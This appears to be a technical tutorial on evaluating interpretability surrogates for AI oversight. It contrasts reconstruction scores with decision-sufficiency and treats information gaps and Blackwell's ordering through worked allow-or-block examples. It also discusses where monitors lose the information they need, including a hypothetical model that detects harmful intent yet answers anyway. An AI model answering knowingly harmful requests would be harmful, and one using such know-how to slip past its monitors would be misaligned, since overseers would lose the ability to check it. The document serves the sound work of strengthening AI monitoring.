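# When a surrogate model preserves the information that oversight decisions need

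## Surrogates, reconstruction error and the decisions that rest on them

People who oversee AI models usually work from a surrogate, a simpler and more readable stand-in for the model or part of it, because the model's internal state consists of very long lists of numbers. Researchers commonly grade a surrogate by how accurately they can rebuild the original numbers from it.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which household products are dangerous to mix, and the chatbot drafts an answer. An overseer, who may be a person or another program, must allow the answer, question the user further, or block it. The user could be a worried parent or someone who means to hurt a flatmate. The overseer sees only a short summary of the model's internal state, and the summary scores 98% on reconstruction. That score does not settle whether the summary has kept what the model inferred about the user's purpose,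 because the missing 2% may be noise or may contain the information the overseer needs to decide.

### Activations and their stand-ins

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a vector of numbers called the activation, written h. The activation has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model, and several thousand in larger models. Later layers compute from these vectors, so anything the model has inferred about the topic or the user must be somewhere in them to affect the answer. A single entry seldom corresponds to anything a reader could name.

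The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the surrogate with the largest literature; Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, survey 138 studies of its use on language. An SAE is a small network that rewrites each activation as a code, z, in which few entries differ from zero, and then rebuilds an approximate activation, ĥ, from the code. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form, which in the notation used here is:

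z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrices W and the offsets b are learned. The function σ sets negative values to zero or applies a stricter cutoff. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's fixed direction in activation space. There are more features than entries in h, often many times more. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖z‖₁, the squared length of the error plus a penalty on the total size of the entries of z. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries.

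As a toy example, suppose activations have two entries and the SAE has four features, which point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). For h = (7, 1), the encoder takes the dot product of h with each direction and gets 7, −7, 1 and −1. It sets the negative values to zero and, with k = 1, keeps only the largest of the rest. The code is (7, 0, 0, 0), and the decoder returns ĥ = (7, 0).

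Replacement networks approximate a computation instead of a state. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* introduced many readers to the transcoder, a wider and sparser network that takes the input of one of the model's MLP layers (the feed-forward blocks between its attention layers) and predicts that layer's output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced every MLP layer of an 18-layer model in this way. They tested their largest replacement on prompts that the original model completed correctly, excluding the easy ones, and it predicted the same next token as the original on half of them. Small errors at one layer feed into the next and compound.

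A surrogate can also consist of words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description, so the description also gets a reconstruction score. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares this method with activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation in words but do not rebuild it.

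Other surrogates are fitted only to a model's inputs and outputs. For example, an auditor might fit a short decision tree to a network's verdicts on ten thousand loan applications and then read the tree. The natural score here is how often the tree and the network agree. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a definition that covers all of these cases, in which an explanation is a surrogate model specified by the questions it has to answer, the forms it may take, and a measure of discrepancy from the original. Squared reconstruction error is one such measure, and choosing it means deciding which differences matter.

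### Mean squared error and the fraction of variance explained

Mean squared error is the average squared length of the reconstruction error, E‖h − ĥ‖², where E stands for an average over some stated collection of text. The number means little alone, since activations in one model may be a hundred times longer than in another. Researchers therefore divide it by the variance of the activations, their average squared distance from the mean activation h̄, and report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

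FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Perfect reconstruction gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 1. Always predicting the mean gives 0, and a surrogate that does worse than that has a negative FVE. Some papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 1 − FVE.

Take four equally common activations and two surrogates. Surrogate A is the SAE above.

| Original h | Rebuilt from A | Rebuilt from B |
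|---|---|---|
| (7, 1) | (7, 0) | (6, 1) |
| (7, −1) | (7, 0) | (6, −1) |
| (−7, 1) | (−7, 0) | (−6, 1) |
| (−7, −1) | (−7, 0) | (−6, −1) |

The mean activation is (0, 0) and the variance is 49 + 1 = 50. Both surrogates have a squared error of 1 in every row, so both have an FVE of 1 − 1/50 = 0.98. If the second entry is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, surrogate B preserves this information but surrogate A erases it.

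B uses two active features where A uses one, but the extra feature need not explain the difference. Deshpande (2026) proves in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that two reconstructions can have equal squared error and equally sparse codes while each preserves a different target better than the other does. His construction also needs only two dimensions, with each reconstruction distorting one coordinate and leaving the other unchanged.

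*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that variance in language models can be even more lopsided than in the toy case. A few activation entries take enormous values at a few token positions, so 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers studied lies along one direction, the first principal component. The paper's SAEs reconstructed that direction almost perfectly. If w is the direction's share of the variance and the error along it is negligible, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the overall unexplained fraction. For surrogate A, that is 0.02 × 50 = 1, so it explains none of the remaining variance. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the paper's SAEs had an FVE of 99.96% but left 33.0% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. We can't tell from variance figures what that third contains or whether any decision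 would need it.

Conventions for reconstruction scores also differ in the denominator they use and the tokens they include. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) notes that the customary "explained variance" is often computed without subtracting the mean, so it gives the share of squared length that the reconstruction recovers. If every toy activation gains a constant third entry of 10, which the decoder's offset reproduces exactly, the uncentred score rises from 0.98 to 0.993 with the errors unchanged. The paper also excludes tokens with enormous activations from its scores. These are fewer than one in a thousand tokens, but they account for essentially all of the reconstruction error at layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B.

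### States, actions and losses

A decision problem has four parts: the possible states of the world, the available actions, a table that gives the loss for each action in each state, and a distribution of cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, use the textbook example of whether to carry an umbrella, with payoffs in place of losses. For the overseer, the state s is whether the request is harmful. With two actions the table might be:

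| | Allow | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 0 |
| Harmless | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the posterior probability of harm, given everything the overseer has seen. Allowing has an expected loss of 10p and blocking has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the overseer needs only p from the evidence and should block whenever p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

In this example, 5% of requests are harmful, and the surrogate flags 80% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability p that a request is harmful is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%, after a flag and about 1% without one. If the overseer can only block or allow, the best rule is to block flagged answers and allow the rest. Its risk, the average loss over the distribution of cases, is 0.195, with 0.095 from blocking harmless answers and 0.1 from allowing harmful ones. An overseer with no signal would allow everything,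 at a risk of 0.5. If the overseer can also question the user, at a loss of 0.6 whether or not the request is harmful, questioning is the best action when p is between 6% and 40%. After a flag, p is in that range, so the overseer should question the user instead of blocking the answer.

A signal's value depends as much on the distribution as on the table. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, a flagged request has a 0.8% probability of being harmful. With the two original actions, the overseer should then allow every request, flagged or not, so the same signal has no value.

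The information gap is the lowest risk attainable with the surrogate minus the lowest risk attainable with the full information. In the four-activation example, where half the cases are harmful, an overseer who sees either h or B can decide without loss. An overseer who sees only A still puts the probability of harm at one half, so the best rule is to block everything, and the gap is 0.5. A surrogate is sufficient if it preserves everything the original reveals about the state, and its gap is then zero for every loss table.

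### Two measures of information

Mutual information measures how much, on average, one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a state s and a signal z, it is the average of log [p(s, z) / (p(s) p(z))], and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. It is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. In the example with 5% harmful requests, the overseer starts with 0.286 bits of uncertainty about the state, and the flag removes 0.089 bits. As *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) sets out, mutual information is the value of a signal in a decision problem where the decision-maker reports a probability and incurs a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. When the decision is whether to allow or block a request, mutual information and the signal's value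 can differ. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the flag still carries some information, but it has no value because it should not change any action.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a probability distribution Q is from the true distribution P. It is the sum over outcomes x of P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)], in bits or nats, and equals the average extra surprise of someone who expects Q when outcomes follow P. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. If a model gives two next words even odds, and gives them 90% and 10% after someone alters an activation, the divergence of the second distribution from the first is 0.74 bits, or 0.53 bits with the roles exchanged. Interpretability researchers mostly use KL divergence this way, to compare a model's predictions before and after a substitution.

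### Four questions behind one score

A reconstruction score often has to stand in for the answers to four questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts this kind of substitution, in which a researcher measures one quantity and makes a claim about another, among the basic ways interpretability findings go wrong.

FVE measures how close the rebuilt vector is to the original, on average, over the text used in the calculation.

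To test whether the model behaves the same on the rebuilt vector, researchers put ĥ in place of h, run the remaining layers, and measure the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions or the downstream loss, which is the model's own prediction loss after the swap. Shu and colleagues list these measures with squared error under "reconstruction fidelity", which makes it easy to confuse similar behavior with closeness to the original vector. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a case where the two conflict. They took the MLP neurons of Gemma 3 4B, kept only the most active ones for each token, and passed the result through a trained linear map. This replacement matched the model's predictions better than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, but had a much worse reconstruction error. The map's training objective included KL divergence,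 which probably accounts for some of its advantage.

A third question is whether the needed fact can still be read from the surrogate. The usual test is to fit a readout, a rule that computes a prediction from a representation, and measure its accuracy. Deshpande points out that if every activation is rotated in the same way, readouts of the kind he studies are just as accurate once refitted, but the model's later layers, whose weights stay fixed, would receive input they cannot use. A surrogate can also preserve behaviour while losing the fact. If the later layers ignore the second entry of the toy activations, the model behaves identically on surrogate A, even though the fact about harm is missing. This case should especially worry an overseer, because a model that detects a harmful purpose and answers anyway looks the same from the outside as one that doesn't detect it. Lamsiyah and colleagues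 conclude from their survey that reconstruction, recovery of a specified structure and preserved behaviour should stay separate endpoints.

The last question is whether this overseer, with the training and time available, will decide as well from the surrogate as from the full information. Minimum risk is the risk when the overseer makes the best possible use of the signal. Guo and colleagues treat an ideal Bayesian reader's performance as an upper bound on people's performance, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* observes that people misread AI signals or give them too much or too little weight. In the example with 5% harmful requests, the posterior probability of harm after a flag is 30%. An overseer who blocks only when harm seems more likely than not would therefore never block anything, and the risk would be 0.5, the same as with no surrogate.

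## Sufficiency: when nothing a decision needs is lost

A surrogate that keeps everything the activation reveals about the state is what statisticians call a sufficient statistic. Fisher introduced the term in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922), and the online notebook *Sufficient Statistics* traces the idea to a paper he wrote two years earlier. Suppose a coin is tossed ten times to estimate its bias, and seven tosses come up heads. The seven heads could have come in 120 different orders, all equally likely whatever the bias, so the order adds no information and the number of heads is sufficient.

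### Sufficient codes

A code z is sufficient for a state s if, among activations that share a code, the probabilities of the different activations h are the same in every state. Equivalently, the probability of an activation splits into two factors:

p(h | s) = g(z, s) · k(h)

The factor g depends on the activation only through its code, and k does not depend on the state. Halmos and Savage (1949), in *Application of the Radon-Nikodym Theorem to the Theory of Sufficient Statistics*, treated this factorisation in general. They required all the distributions to have densities relative to one common measure, and noted that the result can fail without this condition. The condition always holds when there are finitely many states and activations.

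As an example, suppose a model has only four possible activations:

| Activation | Probability if harmful | Probability if harmless | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.48 | 0.08 | 6 |
| b | 0.12 | 0.02 | 6 |
| c | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| d | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

A code that gives a and b the same label but gives c and d their own labels is sufficient. Activation a makes up 80% of the occurrences of a and b whether the request is harmful or harmless, so knowing which of the two occurred adds no information about whether the request is harmful. Merging c and d would lose information, because c makes up 75% of their occurrences among harmful requests and 50% among harmless ones.

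Two activations can share a label without loss exactly when their probabilities are in the same proportion across all states. *Statistical reduction before the target is known* (de Heide, 2026) concludes that if no two activations are in proportion, a sufficient code must give every activation its own label. With two states, the ratio of an activation's probabilities under each state is a single number that is always sufficient, and many activations may share it. There is less room for compression when an overseer wants to tell more states apart.

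The Bayesian form of the definition is more convenient for an overseer. A code is sufficient if the posterior is the same with the code as with the activation:

p(s | h) = p(s | z)

If 5% of requests are harmful, the posterior probability of harm is 24% after either a or b, so merging them leaves that probability unchanged. The probability is 3.4% after c and 1.2% after d, and merging them replaces both with 2.3%. The classical and Bayesian definitions agree in finite examples like this one, provided every state has a nonzero prior probability, but de Heide notes that they can differ in more general spaces.

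### The data-processing inequality

An encoder computes z from h without looking at the state again. The data-processing inequality states that such a step cannot increase mutual information:

I(s; z) ≤ I(s; h)

The activation's information about the state splits into two parts, I(s; h) = I(s; z) + I(s; h | z). The last term is the information about the state that the activation adds once the code is known. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the code is sufficient. In the example with 5% harmful requests, the four activations carry 0.0532 bits about harm. Merging a and b leaves that figure unchanged, and merging c and d as well reduces it to 0.0495 bits.

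The inequality applies to every later step too. A better decoder or a more fluent written description cannot restore what the code has lost about the state, unless it draws on another source. The user's prompt is one such source, and if the overseer also reads it, the relevant signal is the code and the prompt together.

### Sufficient for one decision

Exact reconstruction implies sufficiency. If a decoder can rebuild h from z without error, z determines h, so the posteriors given z and given h must agree. The converse is false. In the earlier example with activations (±7, ±1), where the second entry marks harm, a surrogate that keeps only the second entry rebuilds each activation as (0, 1) or (0, −1). Its squared error is 49 against a variance of 50, so its FVE is 0.02, yet it is sufficient for harm. Surrogate A had an FVE of 0.98 on the same activations but lost all information about harm.

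Many overseers need less than sufficiency because they have only one decision to make. A code is decision-sufficient if the best rule that uses the code has the same risk as the best rule that uses the original. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, calls this property Bayes sufficiency and defines it as the existence of a rule, based only on the representation, that gives an optimal action for almost every input. A sufficient code is also decision-sufficient, because the expected loss of each action depends on the evidence only through the posterior, so an overseer with the same posterior can take the same action.

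Here too the converse fails. Sevetlidis gives the example of two inputs whose probabilities of a "yes" label are 0.55 and 0.95. A classifier penalized equally for every mistake should answer "yes" to both, so a representation can merge them without increasing its loss. A forecaster who must report the probability, and is scored by logarithmic loss, needs to tell them apart. The same thing happens with activations c and d. Under the earlier allow-or-block losses of 10 and 1, the threshold for blocking is a 9% probability of harm. Their probabilities, 3.4% and 1.2%, are both below that, so a code that merges c and d is decision-sufficient although it is not sufficient.

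Sevetlidis works out what a representation must preserve for several standard losses, and *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) adds quantile losses to the list:

| Loss | What the code must preserve |
|---|---|
| Equal cost for every misclassification | The most probable class |
| Squared error in predicting a number | The conditional mean |
| Quantile loss | The conditional quantile |
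| Squared error in reporting a probability (Brier loss) | The probability |
| Logarithmic loss over several classes | The probability of every class |

These entries assume that each input has a single best action. The requirement is weaker when actions tie for best. For example, if asking and declining are tied for best for one request and only declining is best for another, the two requests can share a code because declining is a best action for both.

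The two kinds of sufficiency are equivalent when the overseer needs a summary that works for every possible decision. De Heide proves for finite problems that a summary preserves the minimum risk for every loss table exactly when it is sufficient.

### What circuit researchers mean by "sufficient"

Interpretability researchers use "sufficient" for a different property. In work on circuits (the parts of a model that together carry out a task), a component or reconstruction is sufficient if the model can still do the task using it alone. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) applied this test to GPT-2 small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a book to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". They replaced activations with reconstructions and measured how much of the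 model's preference for "Mary" over "John" remained. A companion test of "necessity" replaces each reconstruction with the average reconstruction but keeps the reconstruction error, then measures how much worse the model does at the task.

The circuit test passes the surrogate to the rest of the model, whose weights are fixed, and measures performance on one task. Statistical sufficiency assumes the best possible use of the surrogate and concerns a state that may have no effect on the model's output. A surrogate can have either property without the other. Surrogate A passes the circuit test if the later layers ignore the entry that marks harm. The surrogate that keeps only the second entry is sufficient for harm, but it fails the circuit test if the later layers need the first entry to choose a word.

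### Four risks and three gaps

Decision-sufficiency is a property of the best possible rule, but a researcher usually has one trained probe or controller that makes mistakes. Sevetlidis notes that a probe might fail even when the information is present, because it is too simple, has seen too few examples or was trained badly. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, separate missing information from these other causes. They study a controller that reads a few SAE features, each recorded only as on or off, and decides whether a language model should ask for clarification, decline a request or assist with it. The full state consists of the situation, the policy that governs it and the recorded evidence.

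They compare four risks, with the same actions, losses and distribution of cases throughout:

| Risk | Rule |
|---|---|
| R_full | The best rule that sees the full state |
| R_code | The best rule of any kind that sees only the code |
| R_allowed | The best rule on the code within a permitted family, such as linear rules |
| R_fitted | The rule that training actually produced |

No risk in the table can be lower than the one above it, since each row narrows the choice of rules. The excess risk of the fitted rule is therefore the sum of three gaps, none of them negative:

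R_fitted − R_full = (R_code − R_full) + (R_allowed − R_code) + (R_fitted − R_allowed)

Li and Shen call these the information gap, the accessibility gap and the fitting gap. The code is decision-sufficient when the information gap is zero.

Suppose a code has two on/off features, all four combinations are equally common, and a request is harmful when exactly one feature is on. A lookup table decides every case correctly, so the information gap is zero. A linear rule, which blocks when a weighted sum of the features passes a threshold, must get at least one combination wrong. With the losses of 10 and 1, the best linear rule blocks one harmless combination, and its risk of 0.25 is the accessibility gap. If training on too few examples yields a rule that blocks everything, the risk rises to 0.5, and the additional 0.25 is the fitting gap. A researcher who saw only the 0.5 might blame the features,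 although they contain everything the decision needs.

More training data can reduce the fitting gap, and a richer family of rules can reduce the accessibility gap. Only a change in what the controller sees can reduce the information gap. The information gap does not show where the information was lost. As Li and Shen point out, the model may never have represented it in the activation, the SAE may have dropped it, or it may have been lost when they selected a few features or reduced them to on and off. To find out, a researcher would have to compute the best risk at each stage. For example, the best risk with h minus R_full is the part of the gap due to the model, and the rest is due to the surrogate.

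### Finding the best rule cell by cell

A code with finitely many values makes R_code easy to calculate. States that share a code value form a cell, and the controller must treat every state in a cell alike. What it does in one cell places no constraint on what it does in another. The best rule therefore takes each cell in turn, averages the loss of each action over the states in it, and picks the action with the lowest average:

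R_code = Σ over cells of min over actions of Σ over states in the cell of P(state) × loss(action, state)

Randomising between actions cannot lower this figure, because the average loss of a mixture lies between the losses of the actions in it. If every listed state has positive probability, the information gap is zero exactly when each cell has an action that is optimal for every state in that cell.

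Li and Shen illustrate a failure with two requests from their data. Both fall under a policy on messages about disability accommodations, which permits help with accessible scheduling and referrals and forbids fabricating medical documents. One user wants a respectful acknowledgement, accessible meeting formats and a referral to the right office. The other wants a fake clinician's letter. Both selected features are off for both requests, so the controller sees the same policy and the same code, 00. Two human raters scored the model's response under each action, which gave these losses:

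| Request | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement and referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fake clinician's letter | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

A controller with the full state would assist with the first request and decline the second, for an average loss of (0.000 + 0.100) / 2 = 0.050. A controller with only the code must respond to both in the same way. Its best option is to decline both, for an average loss of 0.3125, so the information gap is 0.2625. The whole gap comes from the legitimate request, because declining is already the best response to the other. Li and Shen chose this pair after seeing the results, to illustrate a collision, so this gap doesn't indicate the average size. They also measured gaps over whole collections of requests.

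The gap depends on how common each kind of request is. If 99% of the requests in the cell were legitimate, the controller should assist with all of them, and the gap would be only 0.007. The gap is largest, at 0.30, when four-sevenths are legitimate. A controller that doesn't know the mix can keep its expected excess loss at 0.30 on each request by declining with probability 4/7 and assisting with probability 3/7, and no other probabilities give a smaller maximum. This excess loss, measured against the best available for each state, is called regret. Li and Shen prove that the smallest achievable maximum regret in a group always equals the largest information gap over all distributions on the group.

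### Conflicts that pairwise checks miss

An auditor might look for collisions by comparing cases two at a time. Li and Shen show with a constructed example that this can fail:

| State | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is optimal in states 1 and 2, assisting in states 1 and 3, and declining in states 2 and 3. Any two states can therefore share a code without loss, but if all three share one, every action is wrong in some state. The expected regret of a controller that randomises is its probability of declining in state 1, assisting in state 2, and asking in state 3. These three probabilities add up to one, so the worst-case expected regret is at least 1/3, and choosing each action with equal probability achieves this minimum. It is unclear how often such conflicts occur in practice. Li and Shen found only one candidate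 among natural-language requests, and it showed no conflict when they repeated the test.

A group of states is a minimal conflict if no single choice, randomised or not, keeps regret within a stated tolerance for all of them, but some choice does so whenever one state is removed. Li and Shen prove that, with m actions, a minimal conflict contains at least two and at most m states. A randomised choice is a list of m probabilities that sum to one, so the possible choices form a shape with m − 1 dimensions, which for three actions is a triangle. The choices acceptable for one state form a convex region of this shape. The upper limit then follows from Helly's theorem, a 1923 result in geometry: if finitely many convex regions in m − 1 dimensions have no point in common, then some m or fewer of them have no point in common.

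For an overseer who can only allow or block, comparing pairs of states is therefore enough. With three actions and 96 states, an auditor needs to check 4,560 pairs and 142,880 triples, and can ignore larger groups. With more than two actions, pairs are still enough if every state has a single best action and the tolerance is less than half the smallest regret of any second-best action.

A code keeps regret within the tolerance exactly when no minimal conflict lies entirely under one label, so minimal conflicts also determine how many labels a code needs. Finding the fewest labels is a colouring problem in which each label is a colour and the states must be coloured so that no minimal conflict is all one colour. In the three-state example, the only minimal conflict is the triple, so two labels suffice, one for states 1 and 2 and another for state 3. An auditor who checked only pairs would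 wrongly conclude that one label was enough. A redesign must also account for conflicts between states that the old code kept apart, since the new code may merge them.

A code never needs more labels than there are actions, because it can label each state with its best action. An overseer who chooses between asking, declining and assisting could use just three labels, which fit in two bits, while the activation has hundreds or thousands of entries. The two features in the collision example also provide two bits, but they fail because they group requests that need different actions. Adding features helps only if the new ones separate those requests. A code based on the best actions is hard to build, because its encoder must already have solved the decision problem.

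### How the verdict depends on the problem

A code that passes for one decision problem may fail after a small change to the problem. Merging activations c and d costs nothing in the original allow-or-block problem, but it does in each of these variants:

| Change to the problem | Information gap from merging c and d |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Loss for allowing a harmful answer rises from 10 to 50 | 0.1775 |
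| Share of harmful requests rises from 5% to 20% | 0.16 |
| The overseer can also order a quick check, at a loss of 0.2 in either state | 0.0365 |

When the loss rises to 50, the overseer should block above a 2% probability of harm, which falls between the posteriors for c and d. The higher share of harmful requests moves the posteriors to 14% and 5%, on either side of the old threshold of 9%. The quick check is worth doing for c but not for d.

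Giving the controller another action can also narrow a gap. Suppose the controller in the collision example could offer help with referrals while refusing to fabricate documents, at a loss of 0.05 on either request. The gap would fall from 0.2625 to 0.025 with the code unchanged.

Merging a and b is safe under all these changes because the resulting code is sufficient for harm. De Heide shows why the base rate doesn't affect sufficiency. Changing the prior has the same effect on risk as rescaling the losses, so a code that works for every loss table also works for every base rate. But sufficiency depends on the choice of states. If a came mostly from people at risk of hurting themselves and b from people who meant to hurt others, an overseer who wanted to respond differently to the two groups would need to keep a and b separate. Sufficiency also depends on how often each activation occurs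 in each state, so a new style of attack that changes those frequencies can make a sufficient code insufficient.

In practice the loss table is uncertain. Li and Shen's human raters and their automatic judge agreed on the full set of best actions in only 31% of the cases that both scored. The gap also depends on what is rated. On one collection, a two-feature code had a gap of 0.117 under a weighted score for safety, policy adherence, usefulness, factuality and overall quality, but 0.052 when only the safety ratings counted. Random errors in the ratings can create a gap where none exists by making different actions look best in states where all actions are equally good. If no loss is off by more than r, the gap is off by at most 2r. In the collision example, at least one of the six losses would have to be wrong by 0.13 or more for the gap to vanish.

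A measured gap of zero can be misleading too. Activations are vectors of real numbers that hardly ever repeat exactly, so each case in a finite sample is likely to have its own vector. A lookup table can then assign the best action to every case, and the measured gap is zero even if the vectors contain no information about the state. Li and Shen conclude that such a sample cannot establish a gap for new cases without further assumptions, for instance about how smoothly expected losses vary between nearby vectors.

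## Blackwell's comparison: better for every decision, or only for some

An overseer often has to choose a surrogate before knowing which decisions it will serve. The safest choice would be one that is at least as good as its rivals for any actions, losses and base rate. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when such a ranking exists.

It helps to write a signal as a table P with one row for each state and one column for each value the signal can take, so that P(s, x) is the probability of seeing x in state s. The flag from the earlier examples looks like this:

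| | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Harmless | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A signal Q is a garbling of P if someone who sees only P's value could produce Q's, using a rule that may involve chance but never looks at the state again. In symbols:

Q(s, y) = Σ over x of P(s, x) M(x, y)

Here M(x, y) is the probability of reporting y after seeing x, and each row of M sums to one. Suppose the person who relays the flags forgets half of them at random. The overseer then sees a flag for 40% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and this weaker signal is a garbling of the original.

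### Blackwell's theorem

The theorem states that Q is a garbling of P exactly when the minimum risk with P is no higher than with Q for every set of actions, every loss table and every prior. P is then said to dominate Q.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, showed that a garbling is never better than the original signal. He proved the converse only for two states and wrote that the general case was not known. Sherman and Stein then proved the converse for signals with finitely many values, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without this restriction.

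One direction is easy to prove. If Q is a garbling of P through M, an overseer with P can always do at least as well as one with Q. The overseer with P can see x, draw y with probability M(x, y), and do whatever the best rule for Q prescribes for y. In every state, this y has the same distribution as Q's signal, so the expected loss is the same. The argument doesn't depend on the losses or the prior, so the conclusion holds for every choice of both.

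For the converse, Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, uses a game between two players. Assume that P is at least as good as Q for every decision. One player chooses a table D, where D(y, s) is the loss in state s of whatever action the rule for Q takes after y. The opponent chooses a garbling M and wants to make this sum small:

Σ over s and y of [(PM)(s, y) − Q(s, y)] D(y, s)

The sum adds, over the states, the loss from running the rule on garbled P minus the loss from running it on Q. Since P is as good as Q for every decision, the opponent can answer any particular D with some M that brings the sum to zero or below. The sum is linear in each player's choice, so by the minimax theorem a single M keeps it at zero or below for every D. If any entry of PM exceeded the matching entry of Q, the first player could put a loss on that entry alone and make the sum positive. So no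 entry of PM exceeds its counterpart in Q, and since the rows of both tables sum to one, PM = Q.

The theorem lets us search for one table M instead of checking infinitely many decision problems. For finite signals, this search is a linear program, which *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) describes as computationally easy. If no such table exists, Q is strictly better for at least one decision.

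Equivalently, as Börgers also proves, P dominates Q exactly when Q's posteriors are averages of P's. Merging activations c and d, for example, replaced their two posteriors with a weighted average. Each action's expected loss is a straight line in the probability of harm, and a sensible overseer picks the action with the lowest expected loss. The minimum of several straight lines can only bend downwards, so averaging two posteriors either raises the expected loss or leaves it unchanged.

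A sufficient statistic ranks equal to the original signal in Blackwell's order. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) defines a sufficient statistic as a garbling from which a further garbling can recreate the original signal. An overseer who sees the shared label for activations a and b can do this by drawing one of them at random, because their proportions are the same in both states. This fails for c and d, whose proportions depend on the state.

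### Ordering what an overseer might see

A typical pipeline starts from the activation and splits into two branches after the code:

- activation h → full code z → reconstruction ĥ
- activation h → full code z → selected features → labels of those features

Every arrow is a garbling because the encoder and decoder apply fixed weights, someone picks the features in advance, and the labels come from a list that predates the case. An ideal reader of ĥ therefore cannot make better decisions than an ideal reader of z, even though ĥ has the same format as the original activation and z doesn't. People are not ideal readers, so a written label can still help someone who couldn't use the raw numbers.

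The two branches generally cannot be ranked. Suppose an SAE has a feature for French text with direction (1, 0), a feature for medical text with direction (0, 1), and a feature for French medical text with direction (1, 1). The codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have the same reconstruction ĥ = (1, 1), but an overseer who sees only the French-medical feature can tell them apart. That overseer cannot distinguish (1, 0, 0) from (0, 1, 0), because the feature is zero in both, although their reconstructions differ. If one decision depends on the first distinction and another on the second, neither view is better for both. However, if no two codes that occur share a reconstruction, ĥ determines the code z, and the reconstruction is at least as good as any selection of features for every decision.

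Codes from two different SAEs are also usually unranked. Each is a garbling of the same activation, but neither has to be a garbling of the other, and SAEs trained from different random starting points can learn very different features. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) prove a related result about models of how hidden concepts generate activations. They adapt Blackwell's order to these models and show that two models can imply exactly the same distribution of activations even though neither is a coarser version of the other.

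### Two states: the ROC curve

When there are only two states, such as harmful and harmless, two signals can be compared using only their receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves. A signal's ROC curve shows the highest detection rate that any rule using the signal, including a randomised one, can achieve at each false-alarm rate. In a choice between allowing and blocking, the risk of any rule depends only on those two rates, so a signal whose curve is nowhere below another's is at least as good for every such choice.

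Blackwell found that with two states, a signal that does at least as well as another on every two-action problem also does at least as well on every other decision. The overseer's lowest expected loss, plotted against the probability of harm, consists of straight pieces joined at bends. This plot is the sum of a straight line and the plots of two-action problems, one for each bend. The straight line adds the same amount to every signal's risk, so any difference in risk between two signals comes from the two-action problems.

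A second monitor, the certifier, identifies 60% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones with certainty and reports "unclear" for the rest. An overseer who acts only on requests it identifies as harmful detects 60% of harmful requests with no false alarms, while the flag detects none at that false-alarm rate. If the overseer tolerates false alarms on 10% of harmless requests, the flag detects 80% of harmful requests and the certifier 70%. Neither monitor is therefore better for every decision.

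With 5% of requests harmful and the usual losses of 10 and 1, the flag is slightly better, with a risk of 0.195 against 0.2 for the certifier. If the loss for allowing a harmful answer rises to 50, the certifier is clearly better, with a risk of 0.38 against 0.595. A single summary of the ROC curve can favor the option with the higher risk. The area under the curve, a common score for probes, is 0.92 for the certifier and 0.85 for the flag, although the flag has the lower risk under the original losses.

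### Why more mutual information is not enough

The same pair shows why mutual information cannot establish that one signal is better for every decision. At a 5% base rate, the certifier carries 0.172 bits about harm and the flag carries 0.089. The certifier also carries more at every other base rate except 0% and 100%, where neither carries any. But mutual information measures value under logarithmic loss, and an overseer who allows or blocks requests faces a different loss. Rauh and colleagues point out that such cases were known long before their work.

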